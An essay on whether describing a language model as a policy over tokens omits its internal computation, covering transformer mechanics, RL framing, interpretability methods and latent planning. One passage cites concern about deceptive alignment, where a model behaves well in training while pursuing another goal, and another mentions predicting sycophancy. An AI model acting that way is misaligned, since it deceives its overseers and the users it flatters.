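# Does describing a language model as a policy over tokens leave out its internal computation?

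## How text generation is described as a sequence of token choices

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. To write a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers often describe this loop in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions receive. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

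The description is compact and exact on its own terms, but it leaves out the extensive computation inside the network between receiving the text and producing the probabilities. Some critics conclude that the description is a poor guide to what language models do. Its users can reply that they never needed it to describe the internal computation. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of both that computation and the formalism.

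### From text to probabilities

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 32,000 to 128,000 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and its own way of splitting text into them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that shows model internals to non-experts, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens.

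Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, as the update equations in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, make plain. With x for the vectors that enter a layer, the two steps are:

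x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and each layer affects later layers by adding information that they can read. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

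The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. That makes 131,072 numbers for a single token position, not counting those computed inside the blocks. All of these are activations, the numbers that a network computes while it runs. The output token is one choice among perhaps 128,000, which amounts to at most 17 bits.

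One position can affect another only through attention. An attention head computes a vector from the residual stream at each position, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, with more weight on the positions that matter more, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from there. After the final layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. One complete run of this computation is called a forward pass.

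A program outside the network then selects the next token. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Either way, it appends the token and starts the next forward pass.

Later tokens don't affect the computation at earlier positions, so running the whole text through the model again for each new token would repeat most of the work. Programs avoid this by saving two vectors, a key and a value, for each attention head at every position. Later positions use the key to work out how relevant that position is, and the value holds the information they retrieve. These vectors are stored in the key-value cache. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual model, describes how later tokens draw on this cache.

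In an unmodified model, the contents of the cache depend only on the text and the network's weights, so the cache is not a separate memory that a text-only description overlooks. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports a direct check in which six models generated 30 tokens each under greedy decoding, once with the cache and once with the full sequence recomputed at every step. The tokens were identical, and the paper calls the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". The runs were short, but the result is what the architecture leads one to expect.

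### The decision process

That fact makes the formal description possible, because in a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the state must contain everything the next step depends on. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives a full version of this description for text. Here, x is the prompt, and y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response.

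- The state sₜ is the prompt plus the response so far, (x, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁). The starting state s₀ is the prompt alone.
- The action aₜ is the next token, yₜ.
- The transition appends the token: sₜ₊₁ is sₜ followed by aₜ, with certainty. A special end token closes the process, and no reward follows it.
- The policy π(a|s) is the probability of token a after the token sequence s.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last. When the end token arrives, the process pays out R(x, y), a score for the complete response.

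The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, π(y₀|s₀) × π(y₁|s₁) × …, up to the end token.

The state has to be the whole sequence so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence about the quick brown fox. Once the text has reached "brown", the state cannot be the token "brown" alone, because the next token also depends on the earlier ones.

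For example, suppose the prompt is "Where is the Colosseum?" and the model answers "It is in Rome." For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | State | Action | π(a\|s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the Colosseum? | It | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | … It | is | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | … It is | in | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | … It is in | Rome | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | … It is in Rome | . | 0.90 | 0 |
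| 5 | … It is in Rome. | end token | 0.95 | 1 |

Multiplying the fourth column gives about 0.28, the probability of exactly this answer.

Three further quantities describe the expected reward partway through an answer. The value V(s) is the expected reward from state s onwards if the model follows its own policy. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the model first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the reward is 1 for any answer that names Rome and 0 otherwise, and that at step 3 the model puts the remaining 0.10 of probability on wrong cities that it will not later correct. Then V is 0.9. Choosing "Rome" has a Q of 1 and an advantage of +0.1, while choosing "Paris" has a Q of 0 and an advantage of −0.9.

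The environment in this decision process does unusually little. In chess or robotics, much of the difficulty lies in how the world responds to an action. Here the world only adds the token to the end of the text. Dubois (2026) points out in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper on language models and world models, that this transition is trivial and that all the content is therefore in the policy. But the formalism takes the policy as given, so the table does not show how the network got from "Colosseum" to "Rome" through all its layers at step 3.

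*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the description of a language model as a policy over tokens exact at the level of token generation. That seems right, with one small proviso. Han and Hu point out that training software and generation software can produce different token probabilities from identical parameters, because they do the arithmetic differently. Strictly, then, the policy π depends on both the network and the program that runs it.

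### Why researchers use it, and at what grain

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, does not need actions or rewards. It adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in existing text. Describing generation as a decision process becomes useful when developers want to train on the quality of the model's own responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the score serves as the reward R. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents treating generation as a decision process as the key step that makes reinforcement learning applicable. Developers don't have to build a separate policy, because the softmax output already is π(a|s).

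The basic training rule follows directly. If θ is the network's parameters and J is the average reward, the gradient of J is the average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. Training samples some responses and shifts the parameters so that each becomes more probable in proportion to its score. Because the transition only appends a token, the rule needs no model of how an environment behaves, but it does need a reward, and text does not come with one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats generation as a decision process whose reward is missing and must be learnt from data. A reward is easier to define for mathematics. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same states and actions for models that reason at length. The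 reward at each step is 1 if the text has reached a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and a token budget sets the time limit.

Researchers have since extended the notation from training to defining behavioural properties. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines one form of introspection as a model's ability to compute facts about its own π(a|s), whereas *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) links introspection to a model's internal states.

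An action can be larger than a single token. Chan and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on human feedback treated the entire response as one action, so the process has a single step in which the model receives a prompt, answers and gets a score. Actions can also be intermediate in size, such as phrases, sentences or turns. Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, trained a model to write data-science code over several rounds, with one whole piece of code as the action in each round. The environment executes the code and returns a reward and a new state, so the next state is no longer just the previous text with the model's tokens added.

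Treating a whole sequence of tokens as one action makes the number of possible actions very large. In the setting of Wen and colleagues, where the vocabulary has 32,016 tokens and actions are up to 256 tokens long, there are about 10^1153 possible actions of full length. Choosing one token at a time reduces this to 256 choices among 32,016 options, or about 8.2 million options in all. It also raises the question of which tokens deserve credit for a reward that arrives only at the end.

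Treating a whole sentence as a single action puts its beginning and end in the same choice, but this only relabels the output and doesn't describe any hidden planning. The sentence's probability is still the product of its token probabilities, and the description still leaves out how the network computed them.

### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers who want to know what the activations hold, or what they do, mostly rely on a few basic techniques.

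A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists grammatical categories and sentence length among the early targets. A probe's success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it.

In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run of a model with those from another and check whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues copy an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to cause the change in that context.

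Steering adds, strengthens or suppresses a direction in a model's activations while it generates text. This direction is usually a feature, which means it represents one recognisable concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for writing in capital letters to a model's activations for a simple query.

Patching and steering have no counterpart in the token-level decision process. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* describes an extreme case. A small model, SmolLM2-135M, was given a question about the language of France, and its residual stream was replaced with the one from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" regardless of which of its thirty layers the swap was made at. This is close to true by construction, since the residual stream determines everything that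 the later layers compute. Still, the formal state was a question about France throughout, so the decision process can only represent the swap as a different policy.

### The objection

The complaint that all this matters, and that the token-level description misses it, comes in several strengths.

The boldest form of the objection is that the description cannot predict what models will do. Barez and colleagues come close to this when they write that developers keep building more powerful systems without fully understanding how these will behave in unfamiliar situations, and that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. The objection fails against π itself, because π(a|s) is defined for every state, including unfamiliar ones. But nobody has π written out in full. Developers have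 only a sample of it, and there are around 10^1153 possible texts of 256 tokens alone. They can always run the model on a new prompt to find out what it does, but then the prediction comes from the network and not from the description. The objection is therefore a serious doubt about inferring unobserved outputs from observed ones, which concerns the evidence rather than the choice of formalism.

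Others accept that the policy description predicts a model's output but deny that it explains how the model produces that output. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. A complete log of the program's inputs and outputs would not be its source code. Likewise, a probability of 0.9 for "Rome" doesn't show how the network used the word "Colosseum" to get there. The gap matters more if models plan. A network might settle on a word several tokens ahead and fit the intervening words to it, or it might choose each token without planning ahead, and the resulting text may not show which. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) regard the extent of such planning as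 unclear. This version of the objection is the hardest to dismiss because the policy formalism has no way to represent the internal computation.

Another criticism is that the description misleads people about what models can do. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls talk of mere next-token prediction a confusion of levels. Training rewarded prediction, but it does not follow that the network works internally by guessing at tokens. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, the essay observes, yet people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. Dubois makes a similar criticism of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2022 that language models cannot plan because they predict tokens rather than states of the world. Dubois says this confuses the form of a model's inputs and outputs with what it represents internally.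 His main example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on the moves of a board game. Researchers could read the full board from its activations with more than 99 per cent accuracy. This does not show that the network plans, since it could represent a board without planning on it, but it does refute the inference that a model whose inputs and outputs are tokens can represent only tokens internally.

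Lincroft and colleagues worry about users who see a finished, confident reply and take it for the product of retrieval or thought. Learning that the reply was generated one token at a time corrects that impression. It is not known whether seeing the model's internals would correct it further. In a trial with 61 non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues compared their tool, which displays and edits activations, with one that teaches the general architecture. The difference in participants' knowledge afterwards was inconclusive, and they claim neither an advantage nor equivalence.

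The standard reply is that every abstraction omits something on purpose. A railway timetable, for example, leaves out the engines because passengers don't need to know about them. Similarly, the training rule can be derived from states, actions, rewards and the probability of each action, without a list of activations. Lincroft and colleagues, drawing on the design researchers Inman and Ribes, make the same point about software in general, arguing that no system reveals everything, so the designer has to decide which parts to show.

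This is correct, but it justifies the description only for purposes where the omitted computation makes no difference, and someone has to show that for each purpose. Even the training rule is a less clear case than it looks, because its derivative is taken with respect to θ, which stands for the parameters of every layer, so the rule still involves the inside of the network.

### Three tests

Whether the token-level description suffices therefore depends on the job, and there are at least three jobs worth separating.

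The least demanding requirement for a description of a language model is predictive sufficiency, which means that the description determines the probability of every output of the unmodified model. The complete policy π meets this requirement automatically. The practical question is how well someone can predict the model's outputs from a limited record of them.

It is harder to predict the effects of internal changes, such as suppressing a feature halfway up the network or patching in an activation from another run. A description has explanatory sufficiency if it also explains why the outputs occur, and so predicts what happens in such cases. The function π has no variable for the suppressed feature, so it needs a supplement. Experiments are needed to find out whether that supplement can be short and intelligible, such as "the network selected its rhyme word in advance", or would have to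 be a copy of the network.

The last job is to predict behaviour after further training. Further training changes the parameters θ, and the resulting policy depends on their starting values. Two networks could in principle produce the same outputs for every input and still behave differently after the same further training. How often this happens with real models is an empirical question that matters to developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task and want to know what else will change.

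## What next-token probabilities contain and what they leave undetermined

The formal case for the token-level description rests on two facts. The text so far determines everything an ordinary transformer computes, and next-token probabilities can express any pattern in text, including one that only appears many words later. Critics can accept both and still object, because networks that work in quite different ways can have exactly the same next-token probabilities, as the choice between "a" and "an" shows.

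### The text fixes the activations

An unmodified model's cache and other activations contain no information beyond the text. A forward pass has no randomness, so with fixed weights and arithmetic, the same text always produces the same activations. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states this as a lemma for the cache. Any randomness in the cache therefore comes from the random choice of tokens.

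*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* describes how the cache entries are computed. The network computes a value by normalising the residual vector at a position and multiplying it by a fixed weight matrix. A key also requires a rotation by an angle that depends on the position. Anyone who has the residual vectors can therefore recompute the cache, and for layers with full attention the recomputed entries matched the stored ones bit for bit. Some models also have layers that attend only to a recent window of text. Keys in those layers depend on the token's place in the window as well, which the text also determines.

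The activations also determine the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. The proof takes any two texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Because a transformer's operations are smooth, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. Some parameters give the two texts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore almost surely avoids the set, and gradient descent does not move the parameters into it later. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two texts had the same vector.

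Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, keeps that token, and repeats this at the next position. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, so that the list of next-token probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt.

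The theorem applies to real numbers, but computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, so some long texts must share a final vector, even if nobody ever finds a pair. This doesn't affect the token-level description, which only requires that the text determine the activations.

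In ordinary models, the text therefore contains all the information held in the activations. But some of that information has to be computed before it can be used. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people who read the number don't know them. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, distinguishes between preserving information and making it accessible to computation. The network's layers make information more accessible by making explicit what the text only implies.

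### Any distribution, one token at a time

The chain rule of probability lets us write any distribution over complete responses as a next-token policy. The probability of a first token is the total probability of all responses that begin with it. The probability of a second token, given the first, is the total probability of all responses that begin with both, divided by the total for the first. Multiplying these probabilities through to the end of a response gives the probability of the whole response, because the intermediate totals cancel. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to set up an exact one-to-one correspondence between distributions over responses and next-token policies.

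Nothing in the next-token format stops the first word of a poem from depending on the last. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Thinking into the Future* that left to right is only one of several possible factorisations, and a program could just as well choose the last word first and work backwards.

An early experiment shows that a network can fail to learn a constraint that next-symbol probabilities can express. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), who already described such models as policies, generated strings of 30 random binary digits and kept only those that contained a particular sequence, or motif. They trained one network on these strings by ordinary next-symbol prediction. They then trained a copy further, using a score for the complete string that included a hand-specified feature for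 the presence of the motif. With 500 training strings, the copy produced the motif about 280 times as often, on average, as the original. With 20,000 strings, the original produced it about as often as the copy. Both networks chose one symbol at a time, so both could express the constraint, but with little data ordinary training did not teach it to the original.

Some distributions also take too much computation to express as next-token probabilities. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) discuss an example in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*: distributions built from a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, where an assignment is more probable the fewer clauses it violates. Scoring a complete assignment is quick, but the probability that the next variable is true depends on every way of filling in the rest, and each further variable doubles the number of ways. They cite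 a result by Lin and others that, for some distributions of this type, even approximating the next-token probabilities takes more than polynomial time or more than polynomial memory, under standard assumptions. No network of realistic size could compute those probabilities. Du and colleagues call such distributions artificial. For natural language, they raise the more modest concern that the right next-token probabilities may take a very large network or a great deal of data to learn.

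### Foresight inside the probabilities

How can the probability of one token reflect what comes later? Blondel and colleagues answer by comparing language models with energy-based models, which score a whole response at once and make its probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the score. Split R into a reward r(s, a) for each token, with zeros everywhere but the end if the score only arrives there. Write s′ for the text after token a joins it. The policy that reproduces the energy-based model then follows from two equations:

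V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′))

π(a|s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))

The upper equation is the soft Bellman equation of reinforcement learning. V is zero for a finished response, and the equation works backwards from there. V is the logarithm of the total weight of all the ways to finish the text, where the weight of a response is exp(R), rather than the expected reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

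Suppose a model has to complete "He works as" and only four continuations are possible, with these weights:

- "a banker": 2
- "a clerk": 1
- "an accountant": 6
- "an auditor": 1

After "a", the remaining weights add up to 3, so V is log 3. After "an", they add up to 7, so V is log 7. Before the article, V is log 10. The articles have no reward of their own, so the probability of "an" is exp(log 7 − log 10), or 0.7, and depends only on the weights of nouns that are not yet in the text.

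The same thing happens in training on human feedback. Developers usually reward good responses and penalise the model for drifting from a reference model. Ideally, this training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R), where R is its reward, and then rescales. If developers gave "a banker" a reward of log 3 and the other phrases zero, the weights would become 6, 1, 6 and 1. The probability of "an" would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, even though developers rewarded only whole phrases.

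Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token models can inherently look ahead, provided that they learn the right scores. This is a good argument against the view that the output format alone rules out foresight. We can conclude less from it about trained models, because that condition is hard to meet. The number of steps needed to explicitly convert a whole-response score into a policy grows exponentially with response length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of only ten tokens, there are about 10^45 possible responses.

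Training on examples avoids that conversion, since the best possible next-token predictor already has the correct policy. But a real network only approximates that policy. The paper bounds the resulting KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, by 2T times the largest error in any token score, where T is the maximum length. For 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which is too loose to give much assurance. The numerical tests used tiny synthetic models, for which exact calculation is possible. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a real network has to compute both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures from the past text alone. They suspect that next-token models fail at planning tasks because training falls short of its optimum, not because of the objective.

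Every policy satisfies the equation for some reward, which is another reason not to read planning into it. Suppose the reward for each token is log π(a|s). The probabilities in each state sum to one, so V is zero everywhere and the term for future value disappears. In the example, "an" now has an immediate reward of log 0.7 and "accountant" has a reward of log 6/7 afterwards, but the policy is exactly the same as before. Even a model that only counts pairs of adjacent words satisfies the equation this way. The probabilities are consistent with treating 0.7 either as a sum over future nouns or as just a fact about the article, although the difference can be real inside a network.

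### Two mechanisms with one policy

Two networks could complete "He works as" with the weights above but use different mechanisms. The frequency network has stored 0.7 as the probability of "an" in this context, and it starts to select a noun only after the article is in the text. The noun-first network represents all four nouns and their weights before it writes anything, and it gives each article the combined weight of the nouns that take it. This second network does latent planning, meaning that an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare the text before it.

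We can't tell the two networks apart from any record of their outputs. Both write "an" with probability 0.7 and follow it with "accountant" six times out of seven. Suppose a researcher reduces the weight of "accountant" to zero inside each network at both steps.

| Output | Either network, unmodified | Frequency mechanism, "accountant" suppressed | Noun-first mechanism, "accountant" suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
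| a banker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| a clerk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| an accountant | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| an auditor | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| "an" in total | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The frequency network still writes "an" 70 per cent of the time but has only one noun left to follow it, so auditors become seven times as common. The noun-first network has nouns with weights of 2, 1 and 1 left, so its probability of writing "an" drops to 25 per cent. Someone who knew the original policy perfectly could not tell which result to expect. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on real models.

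The policy determines the effects of some other changes. Boman divides generation into seven stores, including the token history, the work state (activations and cache) and the scores from which a program selects the next token. An experimenter can intervene on a store and measure how much the error rate changes. If the intervention replaces "an" with "a" in the token history, π already gives the probability that "banker" follows, which is two-thirds. π also determines what happens if the selection rule changes, for example to always taking the most probable token, but it doesn't determine the effects of editing the work state.

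More prompts might not let a defender tell the mechanisms apart. If the text before the gap said that the man was hopeless with figures, the noun-first network would lower the weight of "accountant", which would change the article's probability. The frequency network would need another stored number for the new context. If it gave the same 0.7 as before, its outputs would distinguish it from the noun-first network. But it might have the right number stored for that context and for every other context anyone tried.

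### Lookup tables and levels of explanation

The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins like the present one and returns the next line. It converses as well as a person up to that length, but Block argued that the only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its responses as well as on what they are.

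Block's machine is very nearly a token-level decision process whose policy is a lookup table. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next line. Readers who doubt his conclusion that the machine isn't intelligent can still accept the narrower point that a mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't determine the mechanism that produces it. Philosophers call such a mapping multiply realisable.

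The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to ever exist. There are about 10^1153 possible texts of 256 tokens, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted this, since his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. But the objection has some force for real networks, because a model with a few billion parameters can't store a separate answer for every context and has to reuse computation across contexts. Knowing the network's size as well as its policy therefore rules out some mechanisms that the policy alone does not.

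Many different computations can still produce the same next-token probabilities. Du and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to choose its next word well: it can plan ahead, or it can consult a stored table or trained network that holds the results planning would have given. Planning takes time at every word, whereas storage takes memory and training. Their experiments show that a model's outputs may reveal little about which method it uses. They built a lookahead transformer, which samples several continuations of the text and attends to them before predicting the next token. On 50 random logical formulas, it predicted the next value correctly 88.9 per cent of the time. An ordinary transformer with the same four layers was correct 87.8 per cent of the time, but one with five layers reached 88.6 per cent and had the same average loss as the lookahead model. On some tasks, the lookahead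 model also seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using the content of its sampled continuations.

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the computational level (what function a system computes, and why that one), the algorithmic level (which representations and procedure it uses) and the level of physical implementation. The policy π belongs to the computational level. The frequency and noun-first mechanisms compute the same function but differ at the algorithmic level. On this view, π correctly describes one level, and it would be a mistake to use it to answer questions about another.

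The sentence "The model wrote 'an' because most of the weight lies on nouns that begin with a vowel" describes the cause in the noun-first network. It is false of what happened during the frequency network's forward pass, though it may well explain why that network stores the number 0.7, since the training text contained those nouns in those proportions. Du and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general, whose policies may look arbitrary step by step but are more simply explained as shaped by learning or evolution to reach a goal. That explains why an agent has the policy it has, but a researcher who wants to know what suppressing "accountant" will do needs an explanation of what happens during the forward pass.

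### Whether a coarse explanation is enough

Temperature and volume explain the pressure in a tyre better than tracking its molecules does, and defenders of the token-level description can argue that activations are like those molecules. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, looked for variables like temperature and volume in language models. They require a good coarse description to discard detail, be useful in practice, and be approximately closed, meaning that once the coarse state is known, knowing all the activations adds little to a prediction of the next coarse state.

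Their method trains one small network to compress a model's middle-layer activations over the text so far into 128 numbers, and a second to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones. They applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved mathematics problems, and sorted the compressed states into 64 clusters and then 12 broader groups. The groups roughly match phases of work such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols or checking a candidate answer. In every model and dataset they tested, the compressed states predicted their successors better than raw activations or the other summaries they tried.

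Researchers can also use the coarse states to steer the model. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the unmodified model added them one by one, but it used n(n+1)/2 when Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered it towards a cluster they had labelled as retrieving a known formula. Steering towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity had the intended effect on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 for steering with individual features. For the sum from 1 to 61, the model used the formula regardless of steering, so steering seems to select among approaches that the prompt already makes likely.

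This is good evidence that an explanation of a language model can be coarse, but not that the token sequence is the right coarse description. The sequence is closed, because the text and π together give the probabilities of the next text, but it discards no detail. Vast numbers of molecular arrangements share one temperature, whereas in an unmodified model each text produces one set of activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely produce different activations. Once a researcher edits the activations, many internal states can share one text, as in the a/an example. The description is then no longer closed, because the same text can have different next-token probabilities.

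However, the text determines the 128 numbers in an unmodified model, and a reader can often see from the written working that the model is checking its answer. To score their clusters, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared descriptions based on the cluster sequence with descriptions based on the written response. A panel of language models rated the similarity at 5.74 out of 10 on average, higher than for the alternatives.

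The right coarse variables also depend on the question. The researchers tried to predict sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken view, from the first 5 to 10 per cent of a response. States learned without labels did better than chance, but adding labelled examples of sycophancy to the training gave the best results. In the a/an example, π needs only one supplementary fact, that each article gets the combined weight of its nouns. This fact is enough to predict the drop to 1/4 and is far shorter to state than a list of activations.

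### Where the text is not the whole state

Whether the text is a complete state depends on how a program runs the model, and in several common or proposed arrangements it is not.

Some models feed hidden vectors back into themselves. In Coconut, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, the model can take its last hidden vector as the next input in place of a token, and repeat this for several steps before it writes anything. The hidden vector changes during those steps but the visible text doesn't, so the text alone doesn't determine what comes next. If the steps involve no randomness, the prompt still fixes every vector, and the policy's state only needs to add a count of the silent steps to the text. If the vectors include random noise, the state would have to include the vectors too.

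When context is limited, a program can drop the oldest tokens and recompute everything from the remaining text, which is then the full state. Many programs instead delete old cache entries and keep the later ones, which the network computed while the old tokens were still there. Traces of the deleted text survive in the cache, so identical windows of text can have different continuations. The complete history determines the outcome only together with the deletion rule, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the output. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* tested five methods that delete or restrict cache entries, and they reproduced only 5 to 28 per cent of the tokens that the model generated with its full cache.

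To save time, some systems store the cache entries for a document and reuse them whenever the document appears in a new prompt. The reused entries are not exact, because in a full pass the document's tokens would attend to everything before them in the new prompt. *DARIC* (2026) explains that tokens attend to the keys of all preceding chunks in the full computation, but only to keys within their own chunk when chunks are computed separately, and that the errors accumulate as the number of chunks grows. Systems therefore recompute a small share of the entries, though this may not be enough.

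Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Request Order Matters*, tested whether a model's answer to a prompt depends on the order of earlier requests. They had Qwen3-8B copy particular facts from prompts containing 84 short financial documents, always taking the most probable token, and replaced one document between requests. They ran the same prompts in five different orders, keeping the cache from one request to the next and recomputing 5 per cent of the reusable tokens. With a standard method for choosing those tokens, answers to an identical prompt differed in 69 per cent of comparisons between orders. Choosing whole documents to recompute reduced this to 26.1 per cent. Neither batching nor random variation explains the result, because requests ran one at a time and repeating the same order gave identical answers.

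In that system, the answer depends on what other people's requests may have left in the cache. Adding the cache to the state makes it complete again, but the cache consists of activations, so the description is no longer purely about tokens. There is a strong incentive to build such systems, since the shortcut reduced the typical wait for the first token from about 2.4 seconds to 0.4.

Arithmetic results can differ even when the cache is exact. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Programs that serve many users process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the texts then diverge.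 Boman leaves such details out of his scheme because, he argues, they matter for reproducing a run exactly but not for deciding where to intervene. The same argument justifies leaving them out of the policy π in most cases, as long as nobody relies on the last few decimal places of its probabilities.

The remaining exceptions arise because a person usually sees characters, while the state consists of tokens. Boman notes that more than one token sequence can produce the same characters, so two texts that look identical may be different states.

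Providers can also hide reasoning tokens, which the model writes before its answer and the customer never sees. The full token sequence is still a complete state for the provider. The customer sees only an average over the hidden part z:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

where the sum runs over all possible values of z. Suppose a model first writes one of the four nouns as a hidden note, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and then the visible phrase that matches it. The customer again records "an" 70 per cent of the time. In the provider's log, the article is certain once the note is there, and the plan is an ordinary token in the state.

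## Evidence from reading future text in the model's activations

If a plan isn't in the text, researchers can look for it in the activations. They usually record a model's activations at some point in a text and train a decoder to predict from them what the model will write later. Researchers have used this method to predict the next few tokens, the subject of the next paragraph and the length of a whole answer.

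A powerful enough decoder could predict a model's entire response from its activations, even if the model had prepared none of it in advance. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the response, and the activations almost surely identify the prompt, so the decoder could recover the prompt and run a copy of the model. A decoding result is therefore informative about the model only if the decoder is too simple to do this and predicts the response better than a good guess from the preceding text alone.

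### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the tokens beyond the next one from the residual stream vector at a single token and layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New" and the target is "York".

Pal and colleagues' simplest decoders were linear. A stronger one copied the vector into a second run of GPT-J on a different prompt, and the model generated text from there. They trained this second prompt, a string of ten vectors rather than words, to draw out as much information about later tokens as possible. On 1,000 test positions, this method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram model, which is a table of which token most often follows which. The token after next was easiest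 to read from the middle layers, and the next token from the last.

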